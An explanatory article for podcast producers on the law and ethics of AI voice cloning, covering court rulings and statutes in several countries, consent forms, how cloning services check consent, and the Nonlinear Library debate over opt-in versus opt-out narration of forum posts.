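A Chinese court has ruled on who can license the voice on a recording. A voice actor, publicly identified only by the surname Yin, had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in them. The company passed recordings to a software firm, which used them to make and sell a text-to-speech voice. Yin found the voice in videos made with an app whose operator had bought access to the voice.

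The Beijing Internet Court ruled for Yin in April 2024, relying on Article 1023 of China's Civil Code, which gives a person's voice the same protection as their likeness. Linklaters' *Court actions speak louder than words* explains that the Code separates the right in a likeness from the copyright in a photograph or film that shows it, so the owner of a photograph still needs the consent of the person in it. The same applies to voices, so the media company could sell the audiobooks Yin had read but couldn't license a clone of Yin's voice without consent.

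Listeners only had to be able to connect the synthetic voice with Yin from its timbre, intonation and pronunciation, so Yin didn't have to be famous. The media company and the software firm had to pay 250,000 yuan, roughly $35,000. The app's operator paid no damages because it had bought the voice through ordinary channels and was not at fault. Shaun Rein, the author in Shanghai, would have a strong claim over his cloned voice under this reasoning if he could find the people responsible.

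In August 2025 the Regional Court in Berlin ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 for using an AI voice that resembled that of Manfred Lehmann, the longtime German voice of Bruce Willis. The YouTuber, who said the voice came from commercial software, had used it in two political videos that also promoted an online shop. The court based the sum on what it thought a licence for the two videos would have cost. German law protects a voice as part of a person's general right of personality, and the court saw no reason to treat an AI imitation differently from a human one. The YouTuber's claim to be making satire failed because the videos weren't about Lehmann.

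### Tsuda v. TikTok

Japan's first ruling on a cloned voice is especially relevant to producers because it concerned narration. The narrator sounded like Kenjiro Tsuda, a voice actor known for playing Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. Jiji Press' *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use* (2026) reports that an anonymous TikTok account posted at least 188 videos with this narration between July 2024 and September 2025, on trivia, urban legends and the paranormal. The account was called "Nanami" and had more than 200,000 followers, and viewers often remarked on the likeness.

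Tsuda sued TikTok in November 2025 to have the videos deleted, basing his claim on publicity rights and Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act. Amber V (2026) reports in *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed* that TikTok argued the narrator had a "generic male voice" and pointed to the uploader's statement that the AI had learned from a friend's voice. Google similarly defended itself by pointing to a paid actor.

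On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court refused to order the deletion, because the account and its videos were already gone. But it said for the first time that publicity rights can cover a voice. Yamaguchi, in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, quotes the presiding judge, Aya Takahashi: "The human voice is symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait." Under the court's test, using a voice without permission infringes the right if the obvious intention is to exploit the voice's commercial appeal. The voice must therefore have such appeal, which KAI-YOU's *声優 津田健次郎の生成AI訴訟、東京地裁が棄却* (2026) describes as the power to attract customers.

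The test comes from a 2012 case in which Japan's Supreme Court recognised publicity rights in names and portraits. A magazine had printed photographs of the pop duo Pink Lady beside an article on using their dance routines to lose weight. The duo lost because the magazine hadn't used the pictures solely to profit from their appeal. The makers of a podcast that clones an essayist's voice to read the essayist's own argument might offer the same defence, but it would be much harder for the owner of an account that uses an actor's voice to sell ghost stories.

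Reports differ on whether the Tokyo court found that anyone infringed Tsuda's rights. Yamaguchi, who saw a court document, says the judge applied the test to Tsuda's own voice. The Tokyo Ticker, a newsletter that relies on another outlet for this point, says the court left the question open. Either way, the court didn't need to find an infringement to reach its result, so it is safer to cite the case for the general rule. The timing is also discouraging for speakers, because Tsuda waited ten months for a decision and there was nothing left to delete by then.

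The Japanese government is moving in the same direction. The economy ministry has published a note on how unfair competition law might already apply to cloned voices. One of its examples is an alarm clock that speaks in someone's voice. In October the ministry was considering whether to name voices explicitly in the law. A Justice Ministry study group also treats voices as covered by publicity rights. According to the Tokyo Ticker's summary, an actors' union guide to the group's draft warns that a character's name can be enough to identify the actor, and that calling a clip "AI" or "unofficial" doesn't make it lawful. On that view, the name of the "Nanami" account was itself evidence against whoever ran it.

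### Laws that create a right in one's voice

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act), in force since 1 July 2024, gives every individual a property right in their voice. It defines "voice" as a sound that people can readily identify with a particular person, whether it is real or simulated. The definition covers imitations, which California's statute did not cover in Midler's case.

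The Act makes it unlawful to publish or perform someone's voice knowing that the person hasn't authorised it. It also applies to companies that distribute software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice without permission. News, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody are exempt to the extent that the US Constitution protects them. There is no equivalent federal right, since the NO FAKES bill, which would create one, is still a proposal.

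In 2025 Denmark's government proposed a broader rule as an amendment to the country's copyright act. The draft would let anyone object if a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice were shared publicly without their consent. The protection would last for 50 years after death, with exceptions for parody, satire and social criticism. The amendment was due to take effect on 31 March 2026, but parliament may not have kept to that date, so a producer with Danish listeners should check what is in force.

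Copyright acts don't usually include a right like this, because a voice isn't something its owner created. One practical advantage of putting it there is that platforms already have procedures for removing material after a copyright complaint. Someone whose voice has been cloned and who can't afford a lawsuit may care more about getting the clone removed than about damages.

### Fame, commercial value or identity

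These rules protect different things, and the differences matter most to people who aren't famous.

| Rule | What it protects | Could someone unknown use it? |
|---|---|---|
| California common law (*Midler*, *Waits*) | A distinctive, widely known voice, against deliberate commercial imitation | No |
| New York Civil Rights Law (*Lovo*) | A living person's recognisable voice, against use in advertising or trade | Yes, if the use counts as advertising or trade |
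| Japanese publicity rights (*Tsuda*) | The power of a voice to attract customers | Probably not |
| Chinese Civil Code (Yin's case) | A voice that listeners can connect with a person | Yes, if enough people would recognise it |
| German right of personality (Lehmann's case) | A voice as part of the person | Probably, but compensation may be small |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Every individual's identifiable voice, real or simulated | Yes |
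| Denmark's 2025 draft | Everyone, against realistic imitations shared with the public | Yes |

The Chinese rule seems better suited to cloning than a fame requirement, since it depends on whether listeners can recognise the speaker, not on how famous the speaker is. The case for requiring fame is that it stops people from owning a manner of speaking. Thousands of men have a warm baritone, and if each could object to the others, nobody could safely hire a narrator. Judge Oetken had this worry about trademark law. But fame is a poor test when software has demonstrably copied one person's recordings, because there is no innocent soundalike to protect, and the person has lost control of their voice whether or not it had a price.

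### If the voice belongs to a little-known commenter

Suppose the producer of the forum podcast finds a commenter's old conference talk, clones the voice from it and uses the clone to read the comment aloud. The commenter has never earned money by speaking, and perhaps two hundred people would recognize the voice.

In California, the *Midler* rule doesn't help the commenter, who isn't widely known. The state's publicity statute has no fame requirement and sets minimum damages of $750, but the commenter would have to persuade a court that a clone is their own voice and not an imitation like Hedwig's. There is a good argument that it is, since the software worked from the commenter's recordings and no one else spoke the words. The statute also applies only if the producer used the voice in a product or to advertise or sell something.

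In New York, the *Lovo* ruling shows that a claimant doesn't have to be famous, though Lehrman and Sage did sell their voices for a living. It is less clear whether a podcast episode about a public debate counts as advertising or trade. The commenter would have a much better claim if the show used the clone in a paid advertisement for another product. Tennessee's Act avoids most of these difficulties, but the producer could argue that the episode is commentary.

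Under Chinese law, the claim would depend on whether listeners could tell whose voice it was. Most of the audience might not recognise the voice on its own, but the podcast names the commenter before each comment, which tells everyone whose voice they are meant to be hearing. Crediting the words, which is good practice, therefore strengthens the claim over the voice. Leaving the name out isn't a solution, because the author would lose the credit, and Judge Oetken's treatment of "Kyle Snow" shows that giving a recognisable voice another name doesn't make it free to use.

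Even a commenter who has a claim may recover little. The court awarded Lehmann, a well-known professional, €2,000 per video, based on what a licence would have cost. A commenter whose voice has no market price could expect less, and in the United States a lawyer would usually cost far more than the award. The size of the award is a poor measure of the harm, though, since a commenter can fear the same misuses as the voice actors in PRAC3.

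### If a stock voice resembles someone

The producer also worries that they will choose a stock voice in good faith and that a listener will write a month later to say it sounds exactly like a well-known broadcaster.

The *Midler* rule requires deliberate imitation, so an accidental resemblance is not enough. The Tokyo court likewise looked for an obvious intention to exploit the voice's appeal, and Tennessee's Act requires knowledge that the person hasn't given permission. The producer's conduct is therefore important evidence. A producer who searched a voice library for "sounds like David Greene", or hinted at the likeness when promoting the show, will struggle to argue that the resemblance was a coincidence.

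Such evidence can build up even when a company says it hired someone else, as it did with OpenAI in 2024. Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*, said that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded "eerily similar" to her own. OpenAI replied that the voice belonged to a different actress. But Johansson had declined OpenAI's request to voice the product, and on the day the company demonstrated the voice, its chief executive posted the single word "her". OpenAI withdrew the voice, and no court ruled on whether it had imitated her.

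The producer knows less than OpenAI did, because only the company supplying the voice knows where it came from. Ignorance protected the app's operator in Beijing from paying damages, but it didn't protect the YouTuber in Berlin and might not protect a Lovo customer who put "Kyle Snow" in an advertisement. Once a credible complaint arrives, the producer can no longer claim ignorance. Changing the voice for future episodes and regenerating the disputed ones takes an afternoon, so it is hard to justify continuing to use the voice while the supplier investigates.

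A supplier's promise of "full commercial rights" is worth having because, if it proves false, the producer may have a claim against the supplier for the cost. Lovo gave its subscribers the same promise, but any claim they have would now be against a bankrupt company.

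## Obtaining and checking a speaker's consent

A producer who clones a voice needs the speaker's consent, and that consent has to state what the speaker is agreeing to. Paul Lehrman agreed to let a client use his recordings for research, and says the client's company then sold a clone of his voice. The producer also needs evidence that the person consenting is the person on the recording.

### What the consent should state

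Two American states limit how far companies can rely on vague consent. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927* makes a contract clause allowing a "digital replica" of someone's voice unenforceable if the replica does work the person would otherwise have done in person, the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated the replica terms for the person. The rule covers replica performances recorded since the start of 2025. The New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025) sets out nearly the same test.

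A clause fails only if it meets all three conditions, so a vague one may still be valid if the speaker had a lawyer, or if the use fits the contract and the character of the original recording. Using a clone to correct two sentences in an audiobook the narrator has already recorded would probably be acceptable, but using it to read a different book would be much harder to defend. Both laws concern contracts for personal or professional services, so they may not help a forum commenter who lets someone use their voice for free. A specific description is still worth writing, because without one the two sides can later disagree about what the commenter meant.

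SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors, broadcasters and other performers, has negotiated more detailed terms. These terms bind only the companies that sign them, but they show what professionals ask for when they have some bargaining power.

The consent should first identify the recordings the producer will use, because a clone can come from work the speaker did for someone else. The Joint Policy Committee's *AI and Dynamic Audio Commercial Waiver* (2026), which covers personalised audio advertisements, requires the advertiser to pay the performer whichever recordings the clone came from, including non-union work. Making a clone and using it also require separate permissions. Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told members that an advertiser needs a performer's consent to create the clone and further consent to use it in any advertisement.

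SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) summarises an agreement with record companies that requires reasonably specific details of the intended use, in a document separate from the main contract. The agreement generally bars blanket consent, so a company has to ask again for each project. The union's video game agreement requires more detail. According to Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, the employer must state whether the game will generate speech live, as a chatbot does, and whether the clone will have to say profanity or racial slurs. For most uses, an employer can't collect consent for future games when it first hires the performer.

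Narrativ lets performers license clones of their voices for advertisements. Under its agreement with SAG-AFTRA, a performer sees the product and the draft advertisement before accepting or declining, and can rule out whole categories of advertising. But a speaker who approves a script still has to hear the finished audio to judge how the software reads it.

The consent should also state where the audio will appear, for how long, and what the speaker earns. Under the advertising terms, each AI-generated commercial costs a fee of $600.60, and digital use costs from $521.92 for four weeks to $1,670.15 for a year. A commercial that runs for a year therefore costs at least $2,270.75, before pension and health contributions. Under the video game agreement, employers pay by the line (about ten words) and must report within 90 days of release which characters used a clone and how they calculated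 the pay. That report addresses the voice actors' complaint in PRAC3 that they couldn't track their recordings after delivery. If a podcast producer pays nothing, the consent should state that too.

Speakers can easily withdraw consent for audio that doesn't exist yet. Performers can refuse to let an advertiser use their clone in a particular commercial, and the game agreement lets them suspend consent during a strike, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. Withdrawing consent is harder after publication, since listeners may have downloaded the audio. The record companies' agreement provides for taking down tracks when consent is in dispute, with damages if the company is slow. A podcast producer can likewise promise to replace the file on the feed, but not to recover every copy.

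Finally, the consent should say what happens to the voice model. The advertising terms require producers to delete all copies of an actor's voice when the employment ends, and Narrativ has to delete both the clone and the recordings used to make it if a performer leaves. The company holding the clone may also fail, as Lovo did. SAG-AFTRA explains in a bulletin on its agreement for independent games that anyone who buys a failed company's assets would need the performer's consent for future use. A producer who uses a commercial cloning service has to get the clone deleted there too, because deleting the audio files does not remove the service's copy.

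### Findaway Voices and consent to training

In February 2023, authors and narrators noticed that the distribution agreement of Findaway Voices, an audiobook producer and distributor popular with self-published authors, let Apple use their audiobook files for "machine learning". Writer Beware's *Findaway Voices, Machine Learning, and the New Rights Frontier* found that the clause dated back to at least 2019 and sat near the end of the agreement, under "Program Policies", where even careful readers had missed it.

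Only the rights holders, usually authors, accepted this agreement. Findaway's separate agreement with narrators didn't mention machine learning, and narrators whom an author had hired directly had no agreement with Findaway. A narrator who wanted to opt out could only ask the author to do it.

SAG-AFTRA told Findaway that consent to narrate an audiobook covered only the distribution of that audiobook. Findaway and Apple agreed to stop all machine-learning use of the files, including old ones. But the machine-learning clause stayed in the agreement, and authors had to accept it again when Findaway updated its terms that May. One author asked why the clause was still there if the company had opted every book out, and got no answer.

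Spotify, which had bought Findaway, replaced the agreement in February 2024. The first version of the new agreement claimed an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to make "derivative works", which critics feared could include a copy of the narrator's voice. Spotify rewrote the licence a day after announcing it, according to Writer Beware's *Outrage Over New Terms of Use at Findaway Voices Forces Change*. The revised licence ruled out using the files to create "a new, machine-generated voice without your permission".

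That was an improvement for authors, but "your" still referred to the rights holder, so the sentence, read literally, lets an author permit a clone of a narrator's voice. The Beijing Internet Court rejected that arrangement in Yin's case, ruling that the company that owned the audiobooks had no power to license the voice on them.

Ethovox, a company owned and run by voice actors, treats providing a voice for AI training as separate paid work. Under the deal described in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Deal on AI Protections With Digital Replica Company Ethovox*, union members who contribute their voices to its general model receive session fees and a share of revenue for as long as the model exists. A podcast producer is unlikely to train a model, but the cloning service might. The consent should therefore specify whether the service may use the recording for training, and the producer should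 read the service's terms before promising the speaker that it won't.

### Authors who license their own voices

Weber reports that self-published authors can now distribute audiobooks through Spotify in a clone of their own voice made with ElevenLabs' software. The author then controls both the words and the voice, at least at first. If the author later sells the audio rights to a publisher, the publisher gains the right to record the book but not automatically the right to use the clone to do so. A clause that grants both rights could let the publisher issue an abridgement, or a reading in a language the author doesn't speak, in what sounds like the author's voice.

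Audible's scheme for professional narrators offers a better model. ACX, Audible's audiobook marketplace, announced in *Now in Beta* that narrators could edit recordings made with clones of their voices and choose how to be paid for each title. Audible promised not to use a clone for anything else without the narrator's approval. An author could ask a publisher for the same arrangement, with a separate consent for each book.

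### Consent on behalf of children and the dead

Some speakers, such as young children, can't give consent themselves. A parent usually signs for a young child, but the child has to live with the consequences of the voice clone. Knapp (2026) reports in *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* that more than 900 people in the UK signed an open letter in June 2026 condemning AI clauses in contracts for child voice actors. Consent limited to one production, with deletion afterwards, at least lets the child decide later about any other use.

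When a speaker has died, it is usually an heir who can give legal consent. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024) requires consent before anyone uses a digital replica of a "deceased personality" in a sound recording or an expressive audiovisual work. The minimum damages are $10,000, and the protection lasts 70 years after death. The law exempts uses such as news, criticism, satire and some biographical works. It covers only people whose voice, name or likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died, so it would protect few forum commenters.

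People can pass on these rights by contract, trust or will. A will that leaves the remainder of an estate to a charity can give the charity control of the voice. Otherwise, the rights go to close family, and consent has to come from people who together hold more than half. Suppose an author leaves a widow and two children. The widow holds half and each child a quarter, so she needs the agreement of one child, and the children can't consent without her. Heirs can't recover damages for uses before they registered their claim with the state. California publishes the register online, so a producer can start looking for the rights holders there.

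New York's replica rule is narrower in that it protects only people who lived in the state when they died and had regularly acted, sung, danced or played an instrument for a living, which leaves out most novelists. The law separately restricts the use of a commercially valuable dead person's voice in advertising and merchandise. Until recently, a producer could avoid liability for a replica with a conspicuous notice that the heirs hadn't authorised it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) removed that defence, so a notice no longer substitutes for the heirs' permission. The law firm MSK dates the change to 11 December 2025.

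Barbara Cartland's estate had a commercial reason to let Bolinda introduce her audiobooks with a clone of her voice, since only a handful of her 723 novels were available in audio before the deal. Britain has no equivalent of the California statute, and the estate's strongest legal basis is probably the copyright in the novels.

An estate's permission is not the person's, though. Cartland died before she could have considered a clone like this one, and heirs may profit from saying yes. The discomfort of fans who called the plan "haunting" or "gross" is weak evidence of what she would have wanted. Still, heirs already decide whether to publish a dead writer's letters or sell the film rights to a novel, and requiring the person's own consent would rule out a clone of almost anyone who died before the technology existed.

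The objection becomes stronger as the clone says more. A clone reading a passage Cartland published adds a performance she never gave, but the words and opinions are hers. If the estate writes a new greeting for her to deliver, it is also deciding what she would say. Documentaries that voice the dead raise the same problem. Living speakers can spare their heirs from guessing by stating in their consent whether it continues after death. Under SAG-AFTRA's agreement with the record companies, the companies turn to the estate only if the artist didn't consent while alive.

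### How cloning services check consent

The simplest check is a tick box where the customer declares a right to use the voice. This records the customer's claim, which may help in a later dispute, but doesn't test whether the claim is true. An identity check connects the account to a real person and makes misuse easier to trace. It doesn't show that the customer is the speaker, or that the speaker agreed.

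Some services also keep a list of voices that customers may not clone. In 2024 ElevenLabs introduced "no-go voices" to block copies of the voices of candidates in major elections, starting with the US and the UK. Like the *Midler* rule, such a list protects only people who are already well known.

A spoken consent sentence gives better evidence because the speaker has to take part. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, published a working example in Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025). Its "consent gate" works as follows:

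1. A language model writes two new sentences for each speaker. The first gives consent and names the cloning model. The second is about an everyday subject such as the weather, and adds a wider range of speech sounds.
2. The speaker reads both aloud. The developers recommend recording directly from a microphone and not accepting uploaded files.
3. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording and compares it with the sentences.
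4. If the words match, the gate opens and the cloning model uses the same recording as its voice sample.

Because the sentences are new each time, an old interview is unlikely to contain them. The same recording is used for consent and cloning, so the voice giving consent is the voice that is cloned. The developers acknowledge that the gate isn't foolproof, since matching the words doesn't prove that a live person spoke them, and they suggest also checking where the audio came from. The gate controls only whether the clone is made. After that, the demonstration will read any text in the speaker's voice.

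The large technology companies use a fixed consent statement and a separate voice sample. For *Chirp 3: Instant Custom Voice*, Google Cloud asks for two recordings of up to ten seconds each, made in the same surroundings.

| Service | What the speaker records | What the wording identifies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One of several set consent phrases, plus a sample | The creation of a likeness of the voice |
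| Microsoft | A statement in the same language as the training recordings | The speaker and the company that will make and use the voice |
| Google Cloud | A set consent sentence, plus a sample | Google, as the company making the voice model |
| Hugging Face (demonstration) | Two newly written sentences, which also serve as the sample | The cloning model |

Microsoft's wording is the most useful to a producer because it names the company that will use the voice. Under Microsoft's instructions for professional voices, the names the customer enters must match the spoken ones. But the speaker says only that they are "aware" of the plan, which is weaker than agreeing to it. None of these sentences covers the text, the podcast, the payment or the end date. They can show that a speaker helped to make a clone, but the producer needs a separate document covering everything the clone will say.

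Some providers also restrict who can clone a voice. OpenAI limits cloning from recordings to eligible customers who apply through its sales team, and in September 2025 Google Cloud listed its cloning feature as available only on request. Any customer of OpenAI's developer service can create a voice from a written description without a consent recording, because there is no speaker to record. The resulting voice could still resemble a real person's, and a description that mentions a real broadcaster would count against the producer.

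### Two audits

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice-cloning services. Its researchers tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify let them do it with no technical check that the speaker had agreed. Descript and Resemble AI had extra steps that made cloning without consent harder. The researchers tested what a determined customer could do, so their results don't show how often people clone voices without permission.

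The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at UCLA, examined Speechify. It is dated 27 July and addressed to attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. The testers opened free and paid accounts and cloned the voices of a private individual and of a public figure who had not licensed his voice. The cloning tool displayed a script for the speaker to read and asked the customer to tick a box and enter a name. According to the complaint, the service never verified that anyone had read the script or that the named person had consented.

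The testers then tried texts from known frauds, including a demand for unpaid tax and a call from a grandchild who needed bail money. The service read them without a warning. It also used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to read the message from a 2024 robocall. Speechify required customers to confirm that they weren't uploading a celebrity or politician, but its blog promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator" for pranks and other uses.

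The complaint says Speechify didn't answer Consumer Reports' earlier questions. It is an advocacy document, and it doesn't report how many attempts the testers made or how rival services would have done. Its examples still show that the check could fail completely. The federation argues that displaying a script nobody checks is itself deceptive, because customers will assume it protects people. Regulators or a court would have to decide that legal claim, but either way, a producer can't treat a service's approval as proof of the speaker's consent.

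The complaint proposes live confirmation from the speaker, or confirmation from the speaker's own account. Even a small podcast can do both.

### A consent form for one commenter

If a producer wants a cloned voice to read the commenter's own three-line comment, the consent form will be longer than the comment. That is a good reason to use a stock voice unless the clone adds something. If the producer does clone the voice, a new 30-second recording is a better source than an old conference talk because it avoids the question of who owns the talk.

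The commenter may also want to remain pseudonymous, which rules out a service that requires a full name. A message from the forum account confirms who wrote the words, and a short live call gives reasonable evidence of whose voice it is. The form could then read:

> I posted the comment signed "tidewrack" on 3 November 2026. The voice in the 30-second recording I sent on 10 November is mine. The producer may use only that recording to make a synthetic copy of my voice. The copy may read my comment word for word in one episode, on the podcast's feed and website, for up to two years. The episode will credit "tidewrack" and tell listeners that the voice is synthetic. I am not asking for payment. I will hear the audio before publication and may refuse it. Any other text, language, show or advertisement needs a new agreement. Neither the producer nor the cloning service may train other models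 on my recording or pass my voice to anyone else. I can withdraw at any time by messaging the producer from my forum account, and the producer will replace the synthetic copy with a stock voice within seven days. I understand that some listeners may keep the old file. The producer will delete my recording and the voice model, and have the cloning service delete its copies, within 30 days of publication or as soon as I withdraw. If I die, the published episode may stay up until the two years end, but nobody may make new audio in my voice.

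## Asking first or allowing people to opt out

A signed form works when a producer wants one commenter's voice, but a producer who wants to read out posts by hundreds of authors has to choose a default. Under *opt-in*, the producer uses only posts whose authors have said yes, while *opt-out* allows any post unless its author has said no. Authors who answer get what they want either way, so the default mostly affects people who never reply, often because they never saw the question.

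### The Nonlinear Library

In late 2021 Nonlinear, a small organisation in the effective altruism movement, launched the Nonlinear Library, a podcast feed. Its software collected upvoted posts from the Effective Altruism Forum and two related sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and read them out in one of Amazon's stock voices. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum needed a score of 25 to qualify. Authors who objected could fill in a form to remove one article or all their work from the feed.

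Nonlinear's reasons were cost and reach. It estimated that a human reader would cost at least $30 an episode, compared with about $1 for software, and that a team of readers might manage seven articles a week. It also thought asking every author would make the project unworkable. It said more than 99.9% of authors would be thrilled to reach more people, and the "<0.01%" who wouldn't be could use the form. The two figures don't match, and the second was certainly too low, because one author had already objected and the forum had fewer than 10,000 authors.

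Listeners were enthusiastic. One parent listened to six posts at five in the morning while walking a baby to sleep, and hoped the project would continue however the copyright argument was resolved.

Almost immediately, several readers told Nonlinear that republishing whole posts required permission, and a full reading is indeed hard to defend as fair use. Others replied that only the authors could sue, so there would be no legal problem if the authors were happy. This did not persuade one author, whose data other organisations in the movement had misused on the same reasoning.

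The author who had objected wanted to look at any service that broadcast their work and decide whether to be associated with it, but did not object to audio itself. Another reader worried that nobody can withdraw a recording once it is online. A third thought, correctly, that this depended on how widely people copied it, but a producer can't know that in advance. Nonlinear hadn't planned for authors who delete their posts, and added automatic removal to its to-do list when a reader suggested it.

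The best argument for the project came from a reader who felt uneasy about someone turning their posts into a podcast but would happily let anyone use a browser extension that read web pages aloud. On that view, the Library was only giving people early access to a tool they would all have soon. The comparison holds for listeners, who hear much the same thing either way. But an extension reads the current page, so corrections and deletions take effect immediately, and it doesn't put the post in another organisation's feed.

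One critic doubted that asking was so hard, since software that could find, convert and upload popular posts could surely also message each author and wait for a "yes". Someone replied that they would accidentally fail to answer at least 20% of such messages. The critic expected to miss about as many, but thought silence might sometimes mean reluctance. Others suggested that the forum could add a checkbox to the page where authors submit their posts.

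### An opt-out that failed

The author who had objected filled in the form, even though they had told Nonlinear that a form wasn't good enough. Nonlinear published their posts anyway, and the author found them on Spotify.

Nonlinear replied within minutes, apologised and took the posts down, though it warned that some platforms might take a while to update. It first suspected a data-entry mistake, but the posts had gone out on a separate, one-off channel that lacked the main feed's code for skipping anyone who had opted out. Nonlinear added a step to its checklist for new channels, reminding staff to remove people who had opted out.

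One commenter pointed out that filtering out a username takes about three lines of code, and guessed that fewer than five people had submitted the form. The mistake was small and easy to fix, but it shows a weakness of opt-out that more courtesy wouldn't fix. If someone builds a channel and forgets to include the list of people to leave out, the channel publishes the words of everyone on that list. Under opt-in, the list contains the people who agreed, so forgetting it produces an empty channel. The checklist still depended on staff remembering to use it.

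The failure also created work for the author. They considered setting up an alert for their screen name or deleting their forum posts, which they didn't want to do.

Nonlinear continued the project after the complaints. In its final episode, on 26 September 2024, it told listeners that its feed no longer added anything because the forums now had official audio channels. By then it had published thousands of episodes.

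### The official channels

The replacements also narrate by default. In 2023 TYPE III AUDIO's *Announcement* introduced a pilot, run with the Effective Altruism Forum's team, that used AI to narrate all new posts on the forum. Posts with a vote score above 125 also went out as podcast episodes. That August, peterhartree, Walker and colleagues (2023, *Announcement*) extended the feature to older posts scoring above 100. TYPE III AUDIO set up a similar pilot with LessWrong, where a score of 30 was enough for one of the podcast feeds. LessWrong was still publishing episodes this way in April 2026.

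The forum's team said it could let authors replace the synthetic reading with their own recording. That would give authors who dislike the voice an alternative, but those who want no audio at all would probably have to raise it with the staff.

The official channels still have a better claim to authors' consent than Nonlinear had. Authors deal with the forum directly and can see the audio player on the page before they post again. The Effective Altruism Forum has also published new posts since December 2022 under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse them with credit, so outside producers have legal permission to narrate those posts too. Consent is harder to assume for older posts, because their authors may have stopped visiting the forum long before anyone thought of narrating them.

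### Counting the mistakes

An opt-out system publishes the words of some people who would have refused if asked, while an opt-in system leaves out some people who would have agreed.

Suppose a podcast wants to read posts by 400 authors. The other inputs are assumptions: 1% of the authors object, half of the objectors hear about the opt-out form and use it, and 80% of the willing authors answer a request. The 80% figure is based on the forum reader's guess about their own forgetfulness.

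If the podcast lets authors opt out, four object but only two use the form, so it publishes the other two authors' work against their wishes. If it asks first, it wrongs nobody, but only about 317 of the 396 willing authors reply, so it can't use the other 79 authors' work.

Whether two wronged authors are worse than 79 missing ones depends on how much each mistake matters. If publishing one unwilling author is as bad as losing *w* willing ones, opt-in is better whenever

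*w* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *h*)),

where *p* is the share of authors who object, *r* the share of willing authors who reply, and *h* the share of objectors who use the form. With the assumptions above, the break-even weight is about 40. It falls quickly as objections become more common.

| Share of authors who object | Published against their wishes (opt-out) | Willing authors lost (opt-in) | Break-even weight |
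|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 80 | 400 |
| 1% | 2 | 79 | 40 |
| 5% | 10 | 76 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 20 | 72 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |

Nonlinear's figure of 99.9% willing corresponds to the top row, where opt-out looks reasonable unless one thinks an unwanted recording is more than 400 times as bad as a missing one. If 10% of authors are unwilling, someone who thinks an unwanted recording is only four times as bad should ask first.

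The two mistakes are also hard to compare because one is easier to undo. An author who missed the message can say yes next month and lose only some time, but an unwilling author can't get back the copies that listeners have downloaded. This is a reason to set the weight well above one, though perhaps not as high as 40 for a short post whose author wouldn't much mind.

Some people would reject the calculation. Nonlinear called its reasoning utilitarian, meaning that it added up benefits and harms across everyone. If an author has a right to decide where their work appears, the pleasure of 396 other authors doesn't override that right. Copyright law largely takes this view. The calculation is still useful to people who hold this view, because it shows how much a producer gives up by asking first and how much a better way of asking would recover.

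Sending a reminder would help. If 80% of the willing authors who missed the first message answer the second, the podcast loses about 16 authors instead of 79. The 80% figure is optimistic, since people who ignore one message are more likely to ignore another.

A producer could also write to every author before publication and go ahead unless they object by a certain date. If 80% of objectors read the message and answer it, the podcast publishes fewer than one unwilling author on average, compared with two if it uses an opt-out form that half the objectors never hear about. Neither method loses any willing authors. Writing to everyone first is still opt-out, though, and silence isn't a copyright licence.

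### How many authors object?

The objection rate matters more than any other number in the example, and producers know the least about it. The number of completed opt-out forms is a poor estimate because it leaves out people who object but never heard of the form.

Research on defaults gives another reason not to read much into silence. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed. Most of the people who stayed silent under opt-in would apparently have said yes if they'd had to answer.

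Opt-out came much closer to what people chose for themselves, but only because most people were willing. If most had been unwilling, the same inertia would have enrolled them too. A later analysis of 58 studies by Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) found that defaults had a substantial effect on average, but that its size varied a great deal. We therefore can't assume that either the 42% or the 82% would hold for authors and podcasts.

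The most useful option for a forum is to set no default. It could ask authors to choose "audio" or "no audio" when they submit a post, with neither box ticked in advance. The forum would then learn what share of authors object, and an outside producer could respect each author's choice without messaging them.

Most surveys of authors don't cover AI reading their work aloud. In a 2023 Authors Guild survey, 90% of writers said authors should be paid if companies use their books to train AI. This shows that writers want a say in AI uses of their work, but a writer could object to training and still welcome an audio edition of a free post.

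An incident in November 2026 suggests that the rate can be high when the producer is a stranger who charges money. Archive of Our Own, the fan fiction library whose stories had turned up on WordStream two years earlier, had gone offline after a security incident. A developer used AI agents to collect copies of its stories online and post them on ao3.life, with AI-generated audiobooks that cost money after the first three minutes. *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It* (Cole, 2026) reports that the site promised authors 91% of the profits and said it would hold their share until they collected it. The site closed after about a day. The developer counted more than 2,000 takedown requests and about 11 audiobook sales.

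The number of requests doesn't show what share of authors objected, because one author could send several and nobody has published the number of authors on the site. The developer's apology page also reported a poll in which 3,184 visitors said the site made them happy and 3,057 said it didn't. The poll mixed readers with authors and counted only those who chose to vote, but its nearly even split is far from 99.9%.

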